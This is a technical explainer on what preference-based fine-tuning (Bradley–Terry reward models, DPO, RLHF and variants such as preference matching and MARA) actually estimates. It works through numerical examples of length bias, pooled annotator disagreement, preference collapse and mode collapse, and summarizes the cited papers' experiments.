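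Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if annotators follow the Luce rule and every pair has some chance of appearing in the data, the reward-model loss is lowest when e^r is proportional to p*. Apart from a constant, the loss is the average KL divergence from the annotator's choice probabilities to the predicted ones, which is zero only if the two agree on every pair. Agreement on a pair means r(a) − r(b) = ln p*(a) − ln p*(b), so the difference between r and ln p* must be the same for all responses. In the example, this difference is ln 11, or 2.398.

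To illustrate the theorem, they simulated an annotator who compares numbers between −10 and 10. The annotator's distribution had 40% of its probability in a narrow peak at −2.5 and 60% in a wider peak at 2.5. They drew 32,768 pairs uniformly, sampled a choice for each, and trained a small neural network on the choices as a reward model r. After rescaling, e^r closely matched the annotator's distribution, though they acknowledge that 32,768 pairs is a lot of data for a one-dimensional problem.

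A reward model can't generate text, but a language model can play both roles. If one sets r(y) = ln π(y), the loss for a comparison becomes

−ln σ(ln π(y_w) − ln π(y_l)),

and since π already sums to one, its optimum is p* itself. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, train a model this way and call the method inclusive learning from human feedback (ILHF). It is the DPO loss for β = 1 without the reference model.

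Estimating p* is different from imitating the responses that won. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) takes the second approach, defining true human preference as the distribution of the preferred data. That distribution depends on where the pairs came from. Even if the pairs were drawn uniformly from the four responses, the winners' distribution would be (0.154, 0.229, 0.308, 0.308), which is flatter than p*.

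Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, show how to undo this flattening. Raising the winners' probabilities to a power and rescaling gets closer to p*, but no single power is exact. In the example, the ratio of B to A needs a power of 1.75 and the ratio of C to B needs 2.34. Mikkola et al. derive the correction for each point and estimate it from the comparisons. In most of their tests with simulated annotators, a correction that varied by point was more accurate than the best constant one.

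### The same choices under different annotators

The theorem identifies p* only under an assumption about how annotators choose. Dumoulin and colleagues make this explicit by giving each response a score of the form

f(y) · ln p*(y) + g(y), with f(y) > 0,

and letting the difference between two scores determine the odds of the choice. The Luce rule has f = 1 and g = 0. If the model being trained uses the same f and g as the annotator, the optimum is π = p*. Matching the choices makes the two sets of scores equal up to a constant, and a nonzero constant would make every probability under π larger, or every one smaller, than under p*, which is impossible when both sum to one.

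DPO has f = β and g = −β · ln π0. It therefore recovers p* if annotators judge a response by how probable it is under p* relative to the reference model π0. If annotators follow the Luce rule instead, DPO's optimum is proportional to π0(y) · p*(y)^(1/β). Dumoulin and colleagues trained models in their one-dimensional setting with β equal to 1, 4 and 16, and the results matched this formula.

We can't tell these annotators apart from their comparisons alone. Given the example's win rates, such as C beating A 80% of the time, a Luce annotator has the distribution (0.091, 0.182, 0.364, 0.364). An annotator who judges relative to the reference model has (0.263, 0.316, 0.316, 0.105) if β = 1 and (0.102, 0.245, 0.490, 0.163) if β = 0.5. The relative annotator is hard to take literally, because annotators don't see the reference model's probabilities, and β is a training setting that engineers choose,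 not a property of the annotators.

Even within the Luce family, the annotator's choices don't determine how sharp p* is. Mikkola and colleagues point out that recovering p* exactly requires knowing both the type and the amount of noise in those choices. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b are [p*(a)/p*(b)]^γ. A small γ describes a noisy annotator, whose choices reflect only a fraction of the difference in log-probability. The following distributions all predict that C beats A 80% of the time.

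| γ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.220 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| 1 (Luce rule) | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.108 | 0.432 | 0.432 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but the frequencies are not, and frequencies are what a distribution adds to a ranking.

A mismatch between the model's rule and the annotator's can also be deliberate. Dumoulin and colleagues choose f and g so that training on a Luce annotator's choices produces a distribution proportional to π0^(1−α) · p*^α, for any α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 this distribution is (0.262, 0.287, 0.287, 0.165), and it approaches p* as α approaches 1. DPO does not reach p* in the example for any β, because it always keeps C three times as probable as D.

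### Why a Luce annotator prefers short answers

The Luce rule also works poorly for text of varying length. There are many more possible long responses than short ones, so each long response tends to have a lower probability. Suppose someone gives a long answer 90% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 possible wordings, and a short answer 10% of the time, spread evenly over 10. Each long answer has probability 0.0009 and each short one 0.01. Under the Luce rule, this person prefers a short answer to a long one 92% of the time, even though they give short answers only 10% of the time.

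Dumoulin and colleagues measured the effect using three language models as synthetic annotators. They trained one on all sentences under 50 tokens from a standard news dataset, one on those of up to 20 tokens, and one on those of 30 to 50 tokens. To correct the effect, they raised the probability of each sentence to the power 1/length before applying the rule, so that the annotator compares average probabilities per token. This corresponds to f(y) = 1/length, so the optimum is still p* if the model uses the same rule.

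| Annotator's training sentences | Prefers short to long, Luce rule | Prefers short to long, normalized rule |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 99.3% | 36.2% |
| Short | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Long | 97.3% | 5.3% |

Here "short" means at most 20 tokens and "long" means at least 30. With the normalized rule, the annotator trained on long sentences prefers them, as expected. Dumoulin and colleagues add that real annotators tend to slightly favor longer responses, which would be very surprising under the plain Luce rule.

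Normalization removes the bias toward short text, but it does so by making every choice between long texts nearly random. If one 40-token response is a million times as probable as another under p*, the normalized annotator prefers it only 59% of the time. There is no evidence here that people choose this way either.

### Pooling annotators who disagree

The discussion so far has assumed a single annotator, but real datasets combine the judgments of many people and usually don't record who made which choice. Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which one annotator likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the model learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

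In one example, two groups of equal size score hot, warm and iced coffee. The first group's scores are (16, 8, 1), the second's are (1, 8, 16), and everyone follows the Luce rule. Hot beats warm with probability 16/24 in the first group and 1/9 in the second, which averages to 38.9%. Warm therefore beats hot 61.1% of the time and, by symmetry, beats iced equally often. Hot and iced each win half of their comparisons with each other.

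| Distribution | Hot | Warm | Iced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that prefers hot | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Group that prefers iced | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Average of the two groups | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Distribution fitted to pooled comparisons | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Warm ranks first in the fitted distribution, although it is neither group's favorite and ranks last in the average of the groups' distributions. This happens because averaging the groups' choices is not the same as averaging their distributions. We can't detect the problem from the data, because a single Luce annotator with the fitted distribution would produce exactly these win rates.

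Warm has an average reward (the average logarithm of its score) of 2.08, compared with 1.39 for hot and for iced, so it is the best choice for someone who must serve everybody the same drink and wants the highest average reward. It is a mistake only if the goal is to reproduce the mix of drinks that people want. Whether the model has failed therefore depends on which of the two descriptions of preference training is used.

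The distortion grows when people dislike the compromise. With scores of (10,000, 100, 1) and (1, 100, 10,000), each group wants warm coffee only 1% of the time. But each group prefers warm to the drink it hates 99% of the time, so warm wins half of its pooled comparisons. The fitted distribution gives each drink a probability of one third.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on something the learner can't observe, such as which group an annotator belongs to, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to uniformly drawn pairs ranks responses by their average probability of winning (the Borda count), not by their average reward. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarizes this result. For example, if 60% of people prefer X to Y by a reward gap of 3 and 40% prefer Y to X by a gap of 9, X wins 57% of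 comparisons, although Y's average reward is 1.8 higher.

#### The sentence-length experiment

Dumoulin and colleagues looked for the same failure in a language model. They sampled 2^15 pairs of sentences from the model trained on all lengths and labeled them twice with the length-normalized rule. In one dataset, a coin flip decided whether the short-sentence or the long-sentence annotator judged each pair. In the other, a single annotator judged every pair, using the average of those two annotators' distributions.

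The model trained on the single annotator's choices wrote both short and long sentences, while the model trained on the two annotators' choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. The annotators' average distribution was the same in both datasets, so the difference comes from how the choices were generated.

In the experiment, about 33,000 comparisons were enough to steer the model, even though they covered almost none of the possible sentences of up to 50 tokens from a 30,000-token vocabulary. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model may already concentrate on the small set of sentences that matter, or that steering a model in the right direction may not require an accurate estimate of p*. If the second explanation is right, successful preference training is weak evidence that the model has learned anyone's distribution.

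#### Separating the groups

In the one-dimensional coffee problem, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the annotators without knowing who made each choice. They trained two copies of the model, with slightly different starting parameters, and treated each choice as coming from one copy or the other. The two copies recovered the two annotators' distributions. The approach failed on the sentence-length problem, and it requires knowing the number of groups in advance.

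It could not work in the three-drink example either, because one annotator with the distribution (0.28, 0.44, 0.28) explains the pooled choices as well as two groups do. No method could choose between these explanations from single, anonymous comparisons. Several choices from each person would help, because people who prefer hot to warm would also tend to prefer warm to iced. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore suggest recording annotator identities, or using traits such as age or location if these predict people's preferences. Mikkola and colleagues also recommend learning this kind of reward model from individual rather than pooled data.

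### Starting from an ideal language model

Dumoulin and colleagues begin with the annotator and ask what reward modeling estimates. The 2026 revision of *Beyond RLHF* begins with an ideal language model π* and assumes that annotators choose a over b with probability

π*(a)^γ / (π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ).

This is the Luce rule with adjustable noise and with π* in place of p*. The assumption makes alignment a standard statistical problem of how fast an estimate approaches π* as the number of comparisons grows. The paper derives three training objectives from this assumption.

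- **Preference maximum likelihood** minimizes −ln σ(γ · ln [π(y_w)/π(y_l)]) plus a KL penalty. DPO puts the reference model inside the comparison loss, whereas here it appears only in the penalty, which the paper measures on the model's own samples.
- **Preference distillation** fits a reward model and then trains the language model to reproduce its predicted win probabilities.
- **Reverse KL** fits a reward model and then maximizes reward plus γ times the entropy of the language model, again with a KL penalty.

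#### Reward plus entropy

The reverse KL objective differs from RLHF's only in the entropy term. To see what that term does, leave out the KL penalty and maximize

Σ π(y) · r(y) + γ · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y).

The same steps that gave the RLHF target turn this into

γ · ln S − γ · KL(π ‖ q),

where S is the sum of e^(r(y)/γ) over all responses and q(y) = e^(r(y)/γ)/S. The divergence is zero only when π = q. With γ = 1, q is p*, so a model trained to maximize reward plus entropy has the annotator's distribution as its target. If the annotator's noise level is γ, then q is π*.

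In the example with γ = 1, p* has an expected reward of 1.134 and an entropy of 1.264, which sum to ln 11 = 2.398. The sum is 2.119 for the RLHF target with β = 1, and 1.386 for a model that always produces C, since its entropy is zero.

Entropy measures closeness to uniform, so the entropy term acts as a KL penalty with a uniform distribution in place of π0. Preference-matching RLHF, which the next section covers, also relies on an entropy term. With both the entropy term and the KL penalty, the optimum is proportional to

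π0(y)^(β/(β+γ)) · e^(r(y)/(β+γ)).

For β = γ = 0.5, this is (0.167, 0.258, 0.365, 0.211). C is now 1.73 times as probable as D, halfway on a logarithmic scale between the reference model's ratio of 3 and the annotator's ratio of 1.

Replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution is risky for text, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense. If we add 1,000 nonsense responses to the example, and each loses to A 99% of the time, each has an e^r of about 0.01. Together they add about 10 to a total that was 11, so p* produces nonsense 48% of the time. The RLHF target would barely change if the reference model almost never produced these responses. For p* to be a usable target, the reward model must give nonsense extremely low scores, but its training data contains little nonsense. Dumoulin and colleagues note that p* isn't necessarily a good policy and that methods used in practice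 keep the model near its pretrained version.

#### Why plain RLHF misses the ideal model

*Beyond RLHF* argues that ordinary RLHF faces a dilemma as data accumulate. If β stays fixed, the reference model continues to influence the result no matter how much annotators disagree with it. If β shrinks to zero, the model ends up producing only the highest-reward responses.

The four-response example shows that no intermediate β solves this. With γ = 1 and unlimited comparisons, so that the reward is exact, the forward KL divergence from p* to the RLHF target is 0.305 for β = 1, 0.118 for β = 0.5 and 1.710 for β = 0.1. Its minimum is about 0.110, at β of about 0.44. It can't reach zero because RLHF keeps the reference model's ratio of C to D.

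The paper's simulation has the same pattern. It used ten prompts with ten possible responses each, between 32 and 65,536 comparisons, and γ = 0.5. Even with the best β for each amount of data, RLHF's error leveled off above zero, while the error of the version with entropy kept falling.

RLHF converges to its own target, and the argument shows only that this target isn't π*. Whether that counts against RLHF depends on which target one wants. Someone who regards the reference model as useful evidence about which responses are sensible may prefer a target that keeps some of its influence.

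#### What the guarantees establish

*Beyond RLHF* proves that for all three objectives, the forward KL divergence from π* to the trained model is at most proportional to 1/n with high probability, where n is the number of comparisons. The proofs set the KL penalty to zero and assume that π* belongs to a finite set of candidate models, that log-probabilities don't vary too much, that the comparisons adequately cover the responses π* would produce, and that training finds the exact optimum.

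The bounds differ in how they depend on the size of the search. Write M for the logarithm of the number of candidate language models, m for the logarithm of the number of candidate reward models, and C and c for how poorly the comparisons cover each set. Leaving out shared constants and the allowed probability of failure, the bounds are

C · M / (γ² · n) for preference maximum likelihood, and

M / n + c · m / (γ² · n) for reverse KL.

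If M = 1,000, m = 100, C = c = 10 and γ = 1, the two bounds are 10,000/n and 2,000/n. Poor coverage multiplies the term for the search among language models in the first bound, but only the smaller term for the search among reward models in the second. Preference distillation still trains the language model on fixed pairs, so it has the same bound as maximum likelihood unless a stronger model supplies the responses.

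*Beyond RLHF* overstates this result by presenting it as theoretical confirmation that on-policy methods outperform methods like DPO. The results are upper bounds, and a method with a worse upper bound can still perform better. But the explanation agrees with the one Swamy and colleagues favor, that reward models are easier to learn than language models. The hidden constants also grow exponentially with the range of log-probabilities. If these can differ from their average by 10, the constant in the proof for maximum likelihood exceeds 10^34. The theorems therefore describe how the error shrinks but don't give a practical estimate of how many comparisons a real project needs.

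#### Experiments with the three objectives

*Beyond RLHF* compares each objective with its closest existing method on the Reddit summarization task, using Pythia models. For preference distillation, the closest method is REBEL, which fits differences in log-probability to differences in reward by minimizing squared error. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones, averaged over three random seeds.

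| Method | 2.8 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 | 59.0 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 |
| Reverse KL | 73.0 | 84.0 |

The new objective does better in every pair, though most of the gaps are only one or two standard deviations. The much larger gap between the first two methods and the others isn't a clean test of the theory, because the others trained far longer on new samples.

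On general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preference maximum likelihood achieved a length-corrected win rate of 53.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 44.7% for DPO. Preference distillation achieved 54.5%, compared with 52.0% for REBEL. The methods in each pair scored almost the same on MT-Bench.

These results show that the objectives are competitive, but win rates don't measure whether a model has matched a distribution. The reverse KL runs also stayed close to ordinary RLHF because they used an entropy weight of 0.01 and a KL weight of 0.05. By the formula above, their target still makes C 2.5 times as probable as D.

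Preference maximum likelihood used γ = 0.01 for summaries of about 53 tokens and 0.005 for chat. In the four-response example, γ = 0.01 would make C 4^100 times as probable as A under π*. Such a small value is less strange for whole summaries, because their log-probabilities can differ by dozens or hundreds. It has roughly the same effect as Dumoulin and colleagues' division by length, since 1/53 is about 0.02. But the paper treats γ as a setting to tune, so π* depends partly on which value gave the best results.

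### Winning a comparison and being produced

A more basic objection to treating p* as a target is that a probability of winning measures how often people choose a response over another, not how often they want a model to produce it. Suppose hurried annotators comparing answers to "What is the capital of France?" pick "Paris" over "Lyon" 95% of the time. The Luce rule gives "Lyon" a probability of 5%, but nobody wants a model to answer "Lyon" once in twenty attempts.

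The usual interpretation of Bradley–Terry, which Lambert also gives, avoids this problem by treating the choices as noisy signs of how good each response is. Under this interpretation, the 5% measures the annotators' unreliability, so it makes sense to remove it as noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the related point that a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability that the response is correct.

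The best reply comes from Xu and colleagues, who interpret p* as the distribution of responses a population wants. If two thirds of people want one answer and one third want another, the minority's choices are not errors. They call a model "inclusive" if it preserves this mix and "agglomerative" if it puts all its probability on the most popular answer.

The test case has one prompt and two possible responses. The population's shares are 2/3 and 1/3, while the pretrained model produces the responses with probabilities 0.77 and 0.23. ILHF reached the population's shares, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did not at any penalty strength tested. The more popular response has the higher reward, so reinforcement learning can only raise its probability above 0.77, when it should fall to 0.67. A stronger penalty keeps it near 0.77.

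With only two responses, the share of people who prefer one is also its win rate, so the Luce rule always fits. The coffee example shows that it can fail with three. The rule holds for any number of responses if everyone has one favorite, always picks it when it appears, and skips pairs that don't include it. If s(a) is the share of people whose favorite is a, then a wins s(a)/(s(a) + s(b)) of the recorded comparisons with b, and p* equals the distribution of favorites. If people flip a coin instead of skipping, p* no longer matches that distribution. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the most popular response would beat the next one 60% of the time instead of 62.5%.

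The objection also has less force when the question is about probability. Mikkola and colleagues want to learn an expert's beliefs, so they assume that the expert picks the option that seems more probable to the expert. In one test, they asked a language model to make 220 comparisons between descriptions of houses in California, and the distribution they recovered resembled real housing data in several respects. Annotators of chatbot responses are instead asked which response is better.

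Adjusting γ can't separate mistakes from differences in taste, because it treats all disagreement alike. Setting γ = 0.5 helpfully lowers Lyon's probability from 5% to 0.3%, but it also wrongly lowers the probability of the minority response in Xu and colleagues' example from 33% to 20%. A single choice per pair doesn't contain enough information to tell which disagreements to keep. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again would provide some of the missing information, since careless annotators would sometimes reverse their choices, while people with different tastes mostly would not.

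## Minority and equally good answers under RLHF

RLHF can lose the minority's preferences even when all disagreement among annotators reflects real differences in taste and the reward model describes their choices exactly. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, 60% of people prefer the first, and the reference model produces both equally often. Odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward gap of 0.405, and the RLHF target raises those odds to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model gives the first answer 60% of the time, but with β = 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1 and the share rises to 98%.

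*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. This matters most when someone uses the model to learn what a population wants. In the paper's example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know how its customers are divided.

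The reference model adds its own bias if it favors one of the answers. The table shows how often the RLHF target gives the answer that 60% of people prefer.

| Reference model gives this answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

No single β corrects this for every prompt. If the reference model gives the majority's answer 20% of the time, a β of about 0.23 restores the 60/40 split, but if it gives that answer 80% of the time, no positive β does.

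Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains when the KL penalty is replaced with another of the f-divergences, a broad family of measures that includes both directions of KL. The target is still the reference probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward, and changing the divergence changes only that factor. With an even reference model, for example, a forward KL penalty gives the majority's answer 59.8% of the time at β = 1 and 89% at β = 0.1. Even 89% is less extreme than 98%, but a skewed reference model would still skew the result.

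Xiao and colleagues tested how skewed real reference models are by sampling two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is a cause, since longer responses tend to be less probable. But the skew is little evidence about minority opinions, because a common opinion can be worded in so many ways that any particular wording is extremely rare.

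### Preference-matching RLHF

Xiao and colleagues looked for a term to add to the reward so that the optimum would be the annotator's distribution p*. Suppose that the term for a response depends only on its probability, and write it as R(π). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so

r(y) + R(π) + π · R′(π)

must be the same for every response. If the optimum is p*, then r(y) is ln π(y) plus a constant, which gives

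R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The last two terms don't affect which distribution is optimal, because their average is the same for every distribution. The remaining term, −ln π, averages to the entropy. The previous section showed that maximizing reward plus entropy leads to p*, and this derivation shows that no other term of this kind does. The entropy must have a weight of exactly one, so there is no β to tune.

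Preference matching produced unnatural text when applied directly. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was about 2,344 with preference matching and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. They attribute the unnatural text to meaningless responses, which make p* a risky target for text, as the previous section explained.

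Their practical version, conditional preference matching, uses the entropy term only for responses whose reference probability is at least a threshold α. Less probable responses get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. This restores p* among the responses above the threshold, but it can leave a good response just below the threshold with very little probability. In the four-response example with α = 0.1, only D is below the threshold, and the target is (0.139, 0.278, 0.556, 0.028). C is 20 times as probable as D, compared with three times under ordinary RLHF.

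To measure success, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each test prompt and calculated the KL divergence from the language model's relative preference between them to the reward model's. The table shows the two results they highlight.

| Model and method | Divergence from reward model's preferences | Average length | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
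| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 | 6.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 | 7.08 |

The divergence fell by 29% and 41% but remained large. A model that always chose a response with a reward-model preference of 21% would also score about 1.57. A model that gave both responses equal probability would score only 0.22 on a pair with reward-model preferences of 80% and 20%.

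Entropy also fell, although the method is supposed to encourage variety. The responses more than doubled in length, and many probably reached a limit near 256 tokens. Two responses of the same length tend to have more similar probabilities, so this alone could have lowered the divergence. The metric also uses the reward model as its standard and compares individual wordings, so it doesn't show whether the trained model expresses each opinion as often as people hold it.

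### Equally good answers

The target also favors some answers over others when people like them equally. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare any two responses a and b under the RLHF target p_β:

ln [p_β(a) / p_β(b)] = ln [π0(a) / π0(b)] + (r(a) − r(b)) / β.

If two responses have the same reward, the last term is zero. C therefore stays three times as probable as D for every β, while p* gives them equal probability. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming tasks, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1.

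A small β magnifies even slight differences in reward. For two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward response about 10⁴³ times as probable. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, the two responses are equally probable at exactly one value of β:

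β = (r(b) − r(a)) / (ln π0(a) − ln π0(b)).

In the example, C's reward is 0.693 higher than B's, and the reference model is twice as likely to produce B, so the target gives them equal probability at β = 0.693/0.693 = 1. At any smaller β, C is more likely than B. For A and D, the equal-probability value of β is 0.60, because the reference model is much more likely to produce A. So β determines how much extra reward a response needs to make up for being rare under the reference model.

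*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that every response the reference model can produce keeps some probability under the target. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. At β = 0.1, A keeps a probability of about one in 420,000.

*Beyond Mode Collapse*, a paper on mathematical reasoning, instead attributes mode collapse to the direction of the divergence, arguing that training with reverse KL reinforces the first successful solution the model finds. GX-Chen and colleagues address the general version of this argument with small simulations, confirming that both directions lead to nearly the same result if the model can represent the target. They also show that a forward KL penalty still keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as in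 the reference model. The direction may still matter when training is imperfect, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* changes the target as well as the divergence, so its method doesn't isolate the effect of direction.

### Adjusting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues use the condition for equal probability to design a new reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes a standard reinforcement learning update as follows.

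1. Sample a batch of responses and choose a threshold τ that separates good responses from the rest.
2. Among the good responses, take the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β · (ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)), and leave the other rewards alone.
4. Update the model as usual with the new rewards.

With τ set at the reward of C and D, C is the anchor. For β = 1, D's reward rises from 1.386 to 1.386 + ln 3 = 2.485. This ln 3 bonus exactly offsets the difference in reference probability, as if the reference model produced D as often as C.

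| Target | A | B | C | D | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.803 |
| MARA, β = 1, τ at C's reward | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.261 | 0.904 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.749 | 0.250 | 1.385 |
| MARA, β = 0.1, τ at C's reward | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.386 |
| MARA, β = 0.1, τ at B's reward | 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.155 |
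| Annotator's distribution p* | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 1.134 |

The last MARA row shows why the threshold matters. If B counts as good, it becomes the anchor, and the method doesn't take into account that C and D are better. MARA also isn't designed to reproduce how often people prefer each answer. In the 60/40 example, it would give both answers equally often if both passed the threshold. If only the majority's answer passed, the other would get little probability at small β.

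#### Results

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was correct. With ordinary KL-penalized training, all but one run ended up with a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. With MARA, many runs gave both answers almost equally often, and the format was correct just as often as before.

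They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts using a learned reward model, then tested it on creative questions with a different reward model. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The two MARA rows use reverse and forward KL penalties.

| Model | Test reward | Variety of word sequences | Diversity of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
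| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did better on most measures, although the differences in the number of distinct answers were not much larger than the uncertainty. It did not restore the model's original diversity of meaning, as measured with sentence embeddings. One possible reason is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual responses, so an idea with many acceptable wordings gets more total probability than an idea with few.

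On two drug-design tasks, where a model writes molecules as text, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than an established method did with the same number of reward evaluations. Some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and broader measures of structural variety hardly changed.

### When training loses more variety than the target requires

The target alone doesn't explain the collapse in the task with 1 and 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them. A perfectly trained model would sometimes answer 2, unless the base model almost never did.

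Gradient training favors whichever of two equally good responses is already more common, as an earlier section described, and the effect can be very large. Suppose responses C and D get a reward of 1, and A and B get 0. Suppose also that each response has its own adjustable score and that training follows the exact gradient of expected reward with no penalty.

| Share of correct responses | C | D | Ratio of C to D |
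|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference model) | 0.150 | 0.050 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.07 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.86 | 0.04 | 23 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 112 |

D becomes less common than it was at the start, even though it is always correct. This calculation has no sampling noise. A later section covers how noise can reduce variety further.

A KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward 3, but only weakly when β is small. When the ratio reaches 6, the penalty on C exceeds the penalty on D by β · ln 2. For β = 0.001 this difference is 0.0007, while a wrong answer loses a full point of reward.

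*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* tests this explanation on a grid where an agent can reach four equally rewarded regions. Training with GRPO made the agent concentrate on one region, even with an entropy bonus. Because the rewards were equal, this preference must have come from training. The paper's correction divides each reward by how often that outcome appears in the batch, so outcomes no longer get larger updates just for being common. With this correction, the agent reached all four regions, and the distance from the desired distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003.

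### Annotators who favor familiar text

The preference data can also reduce variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found that annotators tend to prefer responses that are more likely under base models, even when other responses are equally correct. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the prompting method verbalized sampling in 2025, named this tendency typicality bias. A perfectly fitted reward model would preserve this bias, and more data wouldn't remove it.

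To see what it does to the target, suppose annotators judge each response in the example by its original reward plus 0.5 · ln π0(y). The 0.5 is only an illustration. They would now choose C over D 63% of the time, although the two are equally good in every other respect. The RLHF target becomes proportional to

π0(y)^(1 + 0.5/β) · e^(r(y)/β),

which counts the reference model's preference more than once. C is 5.2 times as probable as D for β = 1 and 729 times as probable for β = 0.1. Without the bias, the ratio is 3 in both cases. Preference-matching RLHF would reduce it to 1.73 but could not make C and D equal, because it would correctly reproduce what the annotators chose.

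Some of this may not be bias. A base model also assigns higher likelihood to fluent text, and people may reasonably prefer fluent answers. Comparing equally correct responses doesn't rule out such a reasonable preference.

Verbalized sampling tries to recover the lost variety without further training. The user asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, and a program samples from that list. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports the method's premise, reporting that tuned models can describe a distribution but fail to reproduce it when asked for one answer at a time. It links this failure to instruction training.

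The probabilities may not be the useful part of verbalized sampling, though. On a set of simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o had covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

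### Diversity before and after post-training

Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF can reduce the variety of a model's responses while improving other aspects of its behavior. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions from two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They asked each model for stories beginning "Once upon a time", used another language model to label eight attributes of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name, and calculated the entropy of the labels.

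Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, generally increased variety but did not close the gap with base models. So the explanation can't be a lack of variety in pretraining or the habit of asking for one response at a time.

These comparisons cover every change between the base model and the released version, so they don't isolate RLHF. Springer and colleagues mainly blame supervised fine-tuning on narrow data. In their own fine-tuning runs, models were less varied when they fitted the data more closely or were trained on more examples. A narrow reference model then makes the RLHF target less varied too.

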